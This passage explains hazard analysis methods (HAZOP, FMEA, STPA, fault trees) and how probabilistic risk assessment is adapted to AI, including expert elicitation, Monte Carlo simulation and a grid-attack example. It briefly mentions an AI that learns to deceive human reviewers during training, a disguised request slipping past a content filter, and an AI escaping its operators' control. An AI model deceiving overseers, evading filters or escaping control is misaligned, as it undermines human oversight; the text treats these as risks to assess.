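Before drawing a tree, analysts must identify the event it starts from. Chemical engineers often find these events with a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP). According to *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), a HAZOP requires detailed drawings of the plant and a team from several disciplines, usually five or six people with a leader.

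The team goes through the plant one section at a time. For each section, it combines properties such as flow, temperature and pressure with a fixed set of *guide words*, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For "no flow" at a cooling-water pipe, the team asks why the water might stop, what would happen next and who would notice. For "reverse flow", someone might realise that chemicals could run back into the water supply. The team records each deviation with its causes, consequences and existing safeguards, normally without probabilities.

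The guide words in a HAZOP make the team consider deviations that no one would have thought of in an open discussion. But a HAZOP examines only departures from the design and assumes that the plant is safe when it works as intended, so it is poor at identifying dangers in the intended operation itself.

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts instead go through a system's components, list the ways each could fail and trace the effects up to the whole system. They score each failure for severity, likelihood and how easily someone would detect it, then multiply the scores to get a priority number, which runs from 1 to 125 on the five-point scales that Sulaman and colleagues used. The number helps engineers decide what to fix first, but it isn't a probability and has no meaning outside the table. FMEA also considers one failure at a time, so it can miss an accident that requires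 two failures.

Working upwards from components takes a lot of effort, much of it spent on failures that don't affect safety. In the NRC committee transcript *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), Ray Torok of the Electric Power Research Institute said that an engineer may know exactly how a check valve fails but can't predict the effect on the plant without knowing where the valve is and what it is for. He suggested choosing which components to examine with a method that works down from the harm, and guessed that this might reduce a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages.

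### STPA

In many accidents, no component fails. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that was supposed to switch off its engines when it touched the ground. Sensors in its legs sent false signals when the legs unfolded. These signals were normal for sensors working as specified, but nobody had included them in the software requirements. The software, also working as specified, registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

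An analyst could have included this sequence in a fault tree, since a basic event can be a software error as well as a broken part. But she would have had to think of the sequence first, and she would not have found it by looking for components that might fail.

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) in the early 2000s to find such cases. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller (a person, computer or organisation) gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it, and accidents happen when the commands are wrong for the situation. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, identify *unsafe control actions* and then work out how each could occur.

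A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller doesn't give a command that is needed
- it gives a command that creates a danger
- it gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops the action too soon or continues it for too long

Slides from IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, apply this list to a chemical reactor in which a computer controls a water valve and a catalyst valve. One unsafe control action is closing the water valve while the catalyst valve is still open. The water valve may work exactly as commanded, so the analyst then asks why the computer might give that command. The cause could be a misleading sensor, a confused operator or a rule missing from the software.

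STPA produces a list of dangerous scenarios and the safety requirements that would prevent them. Analysts can start when the system is only a concept, before there are components to put in a fault tree, but they need to know who controls what. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so a company that must show that a risk is below a numerical limit can't do so with STPA alone.

Leveson and Thomas argue that the older methods break a system into parts and so depend on four assumptions: the parts operate independently, they behave the same alone as together, there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and analysts can examine interactions two at a time. They accept that these assumptions were close enough to the truth for older electromechanical equipment. Stamatelatos and colleagues' instructions for drawing fault trees confirm the point about feedback. They tell analysts to cut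 every feedback loop, because otherwise a system would appear as a cause of its own failure. In STPA, analysts mainly study the feedback loops.

### What teams found on the same system

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. They are the method's leading advocates, and the published comparisons are more mixed.

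In the best test of fault trees, FMEA and STPA, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner split 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven and had them apply the methods to the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified significantly more different software safety requirements with STPA, but they had little or no experience with it and also needed more time. They found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

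This supports the claim about finding more but goes against the claim about cost, at least for beginners. It is limited evidence on coverage because a longer list may contain more trivial items. The measure also suited STPA, which analysts use specifically to write safety requirements for systems with a lot of software.

Sulaman and colleagues, by contrast, found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results for a car's forward collision-avoidance system. They applied FMEA to the system and compared the findings with an STPA analysis from an earlier study. The comparison covered only one system, and some of the same researchers had worked on both analyses, so ideas from the first may have influenced the second. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a claim that STPA always finds many more scenarios.

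Other comparisons favour STPA, but several come from its developer. Leveson (2003) reported that an STPA analysis was more complete than a fault tree analysis of the same case. In a study described by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson and colleagues used STPA to analyse an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the results with those of the industry's recommended process, which includes fault trees and FMEA. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. People who invented a method are likely to be unusually good at using it, so an ordinary team might find fewer hazards. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favoured STPA over *functional hazard analysis*, which examines what would happen if each of a system's functions failed.

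The way analysts draw the pathways may matter less than what they look for. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 people from industry and academia used both ordinary fault trees and a version organised around the system's components. The number of correct solutions didn't differ significantly between the two methods, although with so few participants the experiment could only have detected a large difference.

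A more convincing test would use a system that has already had an accident and keep the accident secret from the analysts. Leveson and Thomas say that in some such comparisons only STPA found the cause, but they refer readers to workshop presentations for details. Until someone publishes such a test with several independent teams, the evidence suggests that STPA is a good addition where software and people interact, but doesn't show that it can replace the other methods. The nuclear industry is already combining STPA with other methods. NEI, its US trade association, describes an approach that uses STPA and insights from PRA to deal with systematic failures, including common-cause failures, in digital safety systems.

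### The conditions for PRA

PRA works best on a system with clear boundaries, such as a reactor, where analysts have some hope of finding the important initiating events. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical PRA requires analysts to broadly identify failure modes in advance, and argue that analysts can't do this for the most advanced AI systems.

The system also needs components whose behaviour engineers understand, so that engineers can work out what happens when a pump stops and trust that the same pump will behave in much the same way tomorrow. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people don't meet this condition, because their failures don't follow a stable random pattern. Software with a faulty requirement makes the same mistake every time a particular situation arises, so its failure rate depends on how often that happens.

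A new component also lacks the long failure record that a common type of valve has. According to Leveson and Thomas, the manufacturer of the lithium-ion batteries in one aircraft estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

Finally, pathway analysis depends on nobody trying to defeat the safety measures. Attackers, unlike valves, learn from failed attempts. In Touzet and colleagues' phishing example, the failure of the first 100 attempts shapes the design of the 101st. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent and identical will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

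Attackers can also respond to a new safety measure by choosing another route. In the grid example, according to the fault tree, eliminating stolen passwords would reduce successful attacks from 0.03 to 0.0125 a year. But the criminals might shift their effort from stealing passwords to finding unpatched servers. If this raised the probability of entering through a server from 0.125 to 0.25, the rate would fall only to 0.025.

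## Finding the pathways to harm from a general-purpose AI model

General-purpose AI models meet almost none of the conditions that classical PRA needs. Nobody can list a model's uses in advance, because users keep finding new ones, and its capabilities depend on how they prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Developers are supposed to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

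An AI model's capabilities also change with each new version and with fine-tuning (further training on new data). Even for a fixed version, failing a test doesn't prove that the model lacks a capability, since the testers may have allowed less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Analysts also can't infer a model's behaviour from its parts. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers produce a model through an automatic optimisation process that they can only partly explain, rather than assembling it from components they have designed.

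Attackers and defenders adapt to each other, but according to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models show one likely attack against one assumed defence. The harm also depends on how good the defences are. An AI model that finds software vulnerabilities is much more dangerous where utilities take a year to install updates than where they take a day.

### The PRA for AI framework

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues keep the step-by-step logic of PRA but replace the list of components with a list of *aspects*. These are features of an AI system from which harm could start, or areas of life in which it could end. There are four categories:

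- capabilities, such as planning or acting autonomously
- domain knowledge, such as biology or software engineering
- affordances, such as access to tools or the speed and scale of operation
- impact domains, where the harm occurs, divided into individuals, society and the biosphere

The categories divide into groups, and the groups into about 60 aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues derived these upper levels by asking what any intelligent system needs to perceive the world and act on it. Below them are clusters of hazards and individual hazards, which serve only as examples. Assessors have to add their own from incident databases, specialist catalogues and experts, so coverage at this level still depends on who takes part in the assessment.

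The framework has no category for propensities, one of the Code's three sources of risk. It addresses deception and misalignment elsewhere, but a provider using it to comply with the Code would need to check for such tendencies separately.

In *bottleneck analysis*, assessors imagine that each aspect in turn reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harms become possible. They also consider how an AI system might cause harm through competence, such as by devising an effective scam, or through incompetence, such as by giving bad advice to the managers of a power plant. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, but standard measures such as accuracy mostly detect incompetence.

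Assessors can then look for harms that require two aspects together, such as knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network. With sixty aspects, a patient team could check all 1,770 pairs, but not all 34,220 groups of three. For these larger combinations, the framework relies on known threats and any others the team thinks of.

After identifying a hazard, assessors trace it forward from the AI system to the harm, using tools such as event trees. They also work backward from harms, using tools such as fault trees. To describe what happens between the steps, they can use a set of 26 *propagation operators*, which are named ways a risk can spread, grow or change as it moves through society.

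This breadth makes the analysis shallower. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this tradeoff, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

### From a biased diagnosis to a public health problem

One example is an AI system that helps to diagnose patients. Suppose it misses heart disease slightly more often in women than in men, so that one woman in every 10,000 (an invented figure) goes home with undiagnosed heart disease.

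The source is a capability, drawing conclusions from medical data, and the hazard is incompetence. The first operator is *skew*, because the errors fall on one group. The second is *accrual*, because the errors add up. A hospital that examines 20,000 women would miss two extra cases, too few for anyone to notice, but hospitals that examine 50 million women would together miss 5,000. The third is *correlation*, because when many hospitals adopt similar AI models, they make the same mistake, and a woman who seeks a second opinion elsewhere gets the same wrong answer. The last is *entrainment*, because doctors come to depend on the system and order fewer of the tests that would have exposed the error. The pathway ends in the impact domains, with worse health for a large part of the population.

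An accuracy test at one hospital would probably not have revealed any of this. The operators prompt assessors to ask what happens when millions of people use the system, but they don't provide the answer. Assessors usually have to rely on expert judgment for the societal steps in a pathway.

Backward tracing starts from the harm, women with untreated heart disease, and looks for other causes. One might be a chatbot that tells women their chest pain is anxiety, so that they never reach a hospital. An assessor who only worked forward from the diagnostic system would not have found this pathway. (Under the AI Act, neither pathway might count as a systemic risk, because a much weaker AI model could make the same mistakes.)

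The assessors then choose a band for severity and another for likelihood. There are six severity levels, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic", with examples to guide the choice. A scam that steals about $20 million in total belongs to the lowest level, and side effects that cost $500 billion belong to the fourth. The nine likelihood bands range from at least 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. A fixed table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The wide bands are appropriate because the evidence can't support a claim that the probability of this public health problem is 3.2% rather than 2.9%.

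For every pathway, the assessors also keep a log of their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, possible biases and how much the estimate would change if a critical assumption were wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues call this *uncertainty tracing*. In the example, the assessors might record that the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from a trial in a single country. A reviewer who knew of a better trial could then see what to correct.

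The results go into a *report card*, which gives the highest risk level found in each group of aspects and the highest overall. It also sorts the pathways into six kinds of societal damage, including the failure of critical infrastructure and the breakdown of public health. Reporting the highest level prevents a severe pathway from being hidden in an average. But the report card doesn't estimate total risk, because ten equally likely pathways get the same score as one, even though the chance of harm from at least one of the ten may be almost ten times as high.

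### Choosing representative scenarios

Analysts can instead pick a few scenarios and model each in detail. Jackson and colleagues summarise one such method, developed mainly at the research organisation SaferAI. Analysts classify possible attacks by actor, target and vector (the method of attack), then select representative ones. Four types of actor, five types of target and six vectors would give 120 combinations. Many would make no sense, and analysts would model only a handful of the rest. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have used the approach to build nine risk models for cyber attacks. In a typical scenario of this kind, a criminal group with moderate resources uses AI to attack small businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

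This approach works best for cyber attacks because analysts can take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

The results omit anything outside the chosen combinations. The biased diagnosis would never appear, because it has no attacker. An AI system that escaped its operators' control would appear only if the analysts had listed AI systems among the actors.

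A team that worked through the aspects would probably find both of these, but it might treat the attack on the electricity grid too briefly. If the log had only one line about criminals blacking out a region, readers couldn't tell whether the hardest step was getting into the office network or working out the commands. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that assessors may also fixate on the examples in front of them. Ziosi and colleagues relay a related warning that a taxonomy can look complete when it isn't.

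It seems best to combine the two, using the aspects to search widely and then modelling the most serious pathways in detail. The weak point would be the handover, because a pathway that the first team wrongly placed in a low band would never be modelled in detail.

### Which older methods suit AI

Touzet and colleagues review the classical methods and give an AI example for each. They do not name a best method, and they note that analysts of complex systems often combine several. Their examples suggest that some methods carry over to AI much better than others.

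Their event tree starts with the release of an AI model that can create convincing phishing schemes, which trick people into revealing passwords. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. This works fairly well because the questions have a natural order and each has a yes-or-no answer.

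The fault tree is harder to draw. Its top event is a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, and the possible causes include convincing fakes, a failure to detect them, targeted delivery to persuadable voters and amplification by recommendation algorithms. An engineer can see from the drawings of a pipe with two valves whether one fault is enough (an OR gate) or both must occur (an AND gate), but analysts have no equivalent diagram of an electorate. If two independent causes each have a probability of 0.1, an AND gate gives 0.01 and an OR gate gives 0.19, so a guess about the gate could change the result nineteenfold.

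Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system component by component, but an AI model has no components in the usual sense, so Touzet and colleagues apply the method to the training process. In their example, training rewards the AI system for answers that trick human reviewers, and the system learns to deceive them. Analysts can record this as a failure mode, but their score for its likelihood would be little more than a guess.

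System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) has been described as well suited to complex systems of people and technology. In one example, it is applied to the process by which a company controls what its AI model tells users. The controllers are an automated filter and a human team. In the scenario, the filter approves a dangerous request that a user has disguised, and the human team overrides it too late. STPA fits a provider's safeguards well because the provider knows who controls what inside its own company. It would be harder to use for the later part of the pathway, which runs through criminals, grid operators and the police.

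### Why the total is a lower bound

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient and analysts can stop searching. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has established catalogues. They conclude that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on the risk.

The reasoning is simple. Let *M* be the expected number of harmful events a year from the pathways in the risk model, and *U* the number from the pathways the analysts missed. The true total is

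*R* = *M* + *U*

Since *U* can't be negative, *R* is at least as large as *M*. To show that *R* is below a limit, a provider also needs an upper bound on *U*, and a longer list of pathways doesn't provide one. This assumes that *M* is correct. If the analysts have overestimated the risk from the pathways they know about, their total could also be too high.

In the grid example, the known pathways produce 0.03 successful attacks a year. Suppose the limit is 0.05, and the analysis has missed a pathway in which the attacker is an employee who already has access to the control computers. If such an employee attempts an attack once every two years, and completes steps 3 and 4 with the same probabilities as the criminals, this adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 attacks a year. The total is then 0.055, which is over the limit.

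Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds more useful for comparing safety measures, since a comparison doesn't require the total. That is often right, but a missing pathway can also change the ranking, for example when the grid operator can afford either to eliminate stolen passwords or to halve the chance that its emergency response fails.

| Measure | Attacks a year, known pathways only | Attacks a year, including the employee |
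|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.055 |
| Eliminate stolen passwords | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| Halve failures of the emergency response | 0.015 | 0.0275 |

The emergency response is clearly the better choice once the risk model includes the employee, because it works against anyone who reaches the last step, however they got there. Eliminating stolen passwords looks better only if he is left out. Analysts using an incomplete risk model will tend to undervalue defences like the emergency response, which act close to the harm and protect against pathways nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to prefer the measure closer to the harm when two score about the same.

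### Estimating what the analysts missed

A provider can leave room for *U* in the safety margin that the Code requires, but it needs some idea of how much room. Comparing two teams' lists can give a rough figure. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, and use a method called *capture-recapture*. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the teams list *n*₁ and *n*₂ pathways and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

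*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If each team lists 40 pathways and 31 appear on both lists, the teams have found 49 different pathways between them. The formula gives a total of about 52, so only three seem to be missing.

The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find. Neither is likely, since risk analysts read the same papers and some pathways are far more obvious than others. The same two lists could come from 130 pathways. If 30 are so obvious that every team finds them, and each team has a one-in-ten chance of finding each of the other 100, then each team would list about 40 pathways, and about 31 would be on both lists. Both teams would have missed about 81 pathways, not the three that the formula estimates.

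A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence of good coverage, but a small one is a clear sign that both lists are incomplete. The teams also need a rule for when two pathways count as the same. They should look at which pathways are missing as well as how many, because omitting a single route to a pandemic is worse than omitting ten minor frauds.

Analysts can also test a dated list of pathways by checking whether later incidents followed any of the pathways on it. If 15 of the next 20 incidents did, the list covered three quarters of them. But many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that these may reflect public attention more than probability or severity. The records also often lack the detail needed to match an incident to a pathway. Jackson and colleagues note that the records may not show which tools or AI capabilities were involved, or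 how much the AI contributed. Even a list that covers every incident so far could omit the pathway to a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

Wisakanto and colleagues had experts review their framework but did not put it through such a test. The experts particularly liked the two-way tracing and the way the framework breaks scenarios into steps. The researchers also compared assessment methods and, based on their own judgment, rated PRA "high" for coverage of threats to society and evaluations of AI models "low". They left measuring coverage to future studies, and the framework's spreadsheet tool was still in early user testing. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues still listed methods for assessing coverage among the field's research priorities.

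### Guarantees against the worst events

Another response to the completeness problem is to rule some events out. A *deterministic* requirement is one that a system either meets or fails, with no probability attached. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the remaining risks. They argue that AI should follow the same approach.

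A proof can rule out pathways to harm that nobody has listed. If a developer could prove that an AI system will never send a command to a power grid's control computers, that would rule out every pathway that includes such a command. A requirement to pass tests in specified scenarios would be much weaker, because someone would still have to think of the right scenarios.

Developers can't offer strong proofs of this kind for today's AI models because the models' inner workings are too opaque. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI that is provably safe. Even then, a proof would cover only what the AI system itself does. Criminals could ask it for advice and type the commands themselves, and no property of the AI system could guarantee that the operator's defences would stop them. A provider will still need to estimate probabilities for pathways that depend on other people's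 decisions.

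## Turning pathways into probabilities

There are two leading proposals for quantifying pathways that start with an AI model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm from one attack scenario at a time. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network linking everything that influences a risk, which would be updated as evidence arrives. Both depend heavily on expert judgment because few records show how much AI contributed to an attack.

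### The scenario method

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

expected harm a year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker a year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

In the grid example, five criminal groups that each try twice a year would account for the ten attempts. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.003, so if a blackout costs €1 billion, the expected damage is €30 million a year.

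The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario down into the four factors, and the probability of success into the steps of the attack.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. This is the *baseline*.
4. Choose tests of AI models whose scores could indicate how much a model would help.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change for AI models of different ability. The change from the baseline is the *uplift*.
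6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, in a simulation.

The first step is to select combinations of attacker, target and method, as described earlier. For cyber attacks, there are 560 possible combinations to select from. The team favours kinds of attack that have been common in the past, and concedes that this biases the selection against new kinds that AI might make possible.

Analysts have to judge how finely to divide an attack. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but they can leave out possible routes. An expert asked only whether criminals could get into the grid operator's office network can account for every route she knows of, including a bribed employee. If the analysts instead ask separately about stolen passwords and unpatched servers, the estimate leaves out the bribed employee. They therefore stop dividing a step when choosing the parts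 would introduce more error than making a single overall estimate.

The analysts estimate the baseline from historical attack rates, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist reviews each scenario. These sources are poor because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues add that a baseline will become harder to find as attackers build AI into their ordinary work. Loss of control has no comparable baseline, since it can't happen without AI.

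To test the review, the team altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three, but of one estimate that the team had raised from 70% to 90%, he said only that it felt a little high. A reviewer who had not been warned might well miss an error of that size.

### From test scores to probabilities

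Murray and colleagues use expert judgment to turn test results into probabilities. They order the tasks in a test by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, experts estimate how likely attackers would be to complete a particular step of an attack using an AI model that could reliably solve that task but none harder. The test score can't be used directly as a probability of harm, because a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles doesn't give criminals a 60% chance of succeeding.

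Suppose experts give the second step of the grid attack, moving from the office network to the control computers, a probability of 0.2 for an AI model that can solve only the easiest task, 0.3 for one that can solve the middle task and 0.4 for one that can solve the hardest. Analysts can draw a line through these points and read off a probability for any model that has taken the test. The method's main practical attraction is that they don't need to question the experts again when a new model comes out.

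The approach is attractive only if there is a suitable test. When Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to cyber attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they considered two dozen tests and kept two. *Cybench* has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by the time the fastest human team needed for each. *BountyBench* has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Many of the other tests were multiple-choice or used another AI model to mark the answers, which would make old and new scores hard to compare.

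Neither test measures how well an AI model can deceive people. An expert estimating the chance of tricking an employee out of a password must infer it from the model's ability to solve technical puzzles. AI models also don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, so a model that solves a hard task and fails an easier one has no obvious place on the line.

### Asking experts

*Expert elicitation* is a structured way of obtaining probabilities from people who know a subject. Murray and colleagues use a protocol called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first makes estimates alone and writes down the reasons. The group then discusses the largest disagreements, and each expert makes a second, private estimate. The experts don't have to agree or change their estimates. The analysts then combine the second estimates.

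For each quantity, the experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

Jackson and colleagues mention two alternatives, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) and Cooke's method. In SHELF, a facilitator helps the group settle on the distribution that an impartial observer would hold after hearing the whole discussion. This makes the experts confront each other's arguments, but a persuasive speaker can pull the group towards a wrong answer.

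The mathematician Roger Cooke's method weights experts by their performance on test questions. The experts answer these before the real questions, without knowing the answers, which the analysts already have. One might ask how many utilities reported a break-in last year. For each question, an expert gives a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If she is well calibrated, about one of 20 true answers should fall below her low value, nine between her low and middle values, nine between her middle and high values, and one above her high value.

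An expert's *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert whose answers fall in the pattern 1, 9, 9, 1 scores 1, while an overconfident expert with the pattern 5, 5, 5, 5 scores about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by giving a very wide range. Experts below a chosen calibration score get no weight.

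The weights can change the result substantially. Suppose two experts estimate the probability of the last step of the grid attack at 0.02 and 0.18. With equal weights, the average is 0.1 and the estimated rate of successful attacks is 0.03 a year. If the first expert gets three times the weight of the second because of her record, the average falls to 0.06 and the rate to 0.018 a year.

Murray and colleagues weight their experts equally. They did give them simple calibration exercises as practice, but an expert who did badly would still have counted as much as one who did well. Cooke's method would be an improvement where good practice questions exist. For AI they are hard to write, because an expert who knows last year's attack statistics may have no special insight into what criminals could do with an AI model that nobody has built yet. (How expert forecasts compare with later events is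 a separate matter.)

### Beta distributions and Monte Carlo simulation

An expert's range expresses a distribution of belief, which the analysts need to write as a formula. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the *Beta distribution*, a family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine the curve's shape. Its average is α / (α + β), and for a given average, the curve is narrower when α + β is larger.

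Suppose an expert's best guess is that criminals would get into the office network in 25% of attempts, and the expert is 90% sure that the figure is between 10% and 55%. A Beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 7 fits this closely. Its peak is at 0.25, but its average is 0.3, because the range extends further above the best guess than below it. An analyst who multiplied everyone's best guesses would therefore get the wrong result.

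For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage in dollars, the team uses a stretched version of the same curve, the *PERT distribution*. If *a* is the lowest value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest, its average is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

*Monte Carlo simulation* then combines the distributions. A computer draws one value at random for each factor, multiplies them, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the overall estimate is.

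In the grid example, each of the four steps could instead have a Beta distribution with α + β = 10 and the same average as before (0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1). With the number of attempts kept at ten, the results still average 0.03 successful attacks a year, but half of them are below about 0.014, and nearly nine in ten lie between 0.001 and 0.1. If the limit is 0.05, the average is below it but about one result in six is above it, and a provider that reported only the average would hide this.

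For each run, the simulation picks one expert at random and draws all its values from that expert. This preserves the difference between optimists and pessimists. Suppose one expert thinks every step of the grid attack is half as likely as the figures above, and another thinks every step is one and a half times as likely. If the analysts average the two experts' estimates at each step, they get the same total as before, 0.03 attacks a year. If they calculate each expert's total first, they get about 0.002 and 0.152, which average 0.077, more than twice as many attacks.

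The spread covers only the experts' uncertainty within the scenario the analysts defined. It describes uncertainty about the average attack, so it can understate the risk when a few attacks do most of the damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme events separately.

When several routes lead to the same step, a standard safeguard is to add a *leak* term, the probability of reaching that step by a route the analysts haven't listed. With stolen passwords (0.2) and unpatched servers (0.125) as the listed routes, the chance of getting into the office network is 0.3. A leak of 0.05 would raise it to 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.335. The team sets the leak to zero for simplicity, so its totals also leave out the risk from unlisted pathways.

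### Why small gains multiply

Suppose an AI model makes criminals half as likely again to complete each step of the grid attack.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Break into the office network | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 2. Reach the control computers | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3. Work out the commands | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4. Black out the region despite the defences | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| All four steps | 0.003 | 0.0152 |
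| Successful attacks a year, from ten attempts | 0.03 | 0.152 |

No single step changes much, but the attack succeeds five times as often, about once every seven years instead of once every 33. An evaluator who tested each capability separately might consider every gain tolerable.

The other factors multiply too. If AI also increases the number of criminal groups, the attempts each group makes and the damage per blackout by half each, the expected damage rises about seventeenfold, from €30 million to €513 million a year. Errors multiply in the same way, so experts who are slightly too pessimistic about every factor will greatly overestimate the total.

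Because no probability can exceed 1, a step that already succeeds 85% of the time can improve by less than a fifth. The team doesn't ask experts about uplift for such steps, which saves effort with little loss of accuracy.

These figures assume that every attacker has full use of the AI model. If the provider's safeguards kept the model from the groups behind six of the ten attempts, the rate would be 0.079 a year rather than 0.152. Murray and colleagues leave this factor out of their cyber estimates because determined attackers can still get round most safeguards. They also don't model how defenders would respond or how AI might help them. Because the estimates assume unrestricted AI and unchanged defences, they are useful as a warning but not as a forecast.

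### Nine cyber risk models

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. They compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was the best performance available in October 2025, when the leading models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a model that could solve every task in both tests. AI models have since become much more capable, so the second level is probably the better guide to the present.

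In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of 2025 raised the estimated risk above the baseline, with the largest increase for the amateur fraudster. The estimates rose further for an AI model that could solve everything. The team gives each increase as a multiple of the baseline, with a range that covers the middle half of the simulated values. In the scenario that human experts assessed, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, the average increase was above the top of this range. A minority of very high estimates pulled the average up, so a decision-maker who relied on it would get a quite different picture of the risk than one who relied on the typical result.

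Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more. None of the four factors was the largest contributor in every case, and the number of attempts per attacker never was. This matters for how providers test their AI models, because most tests assess whether an attack would work and give little information about how many more people would try.

The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The rest of the fall was an artifact of the method. The baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, while the new ranges were narrower and more symmetric, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For example, if an attack most likely causes $1 million in damage but could cause anywhere from $0.5 million to $13.5 million, the PERT formula gives an average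 of $3 million. Narrowing the range to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million lowers the average to $1 million, even if nobody has found a reason why attacks would do less harm.

The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions and publishes them so that other experts can say which ones they dispute. Figures have an advantage here over a label such as "moderate", because a critic who thinks the estimated number of attackers is too low can change it and see how the result changes.

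### Language models as simulated experts

Only one of the nine scenarios has uplift estimates from human experts. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. They then revised these after a discussion. The process can take up to a month of part-time work. At that rate, nine scenarios would need 450 estimates from each expert, and few people know both AI and cybersecurity.

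For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model imitate five different professional backgrounds and reason through each task before giving an estimate. One human specialist then checked the results for implausible values. A language model can produce thousands of estimates quickly and repeat the exercise whenever a scenario changes, so a provider could analyse far more pathways.

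The team could compare the simulated experts with the human ones on the ransomware scenario. For the probabilities of the attack steps, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, they were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if three estimates are each 70% lower, their product is less than 3% of the human figure. The increase in total risk that the human experts estimated could be more than ten times the simulated one.

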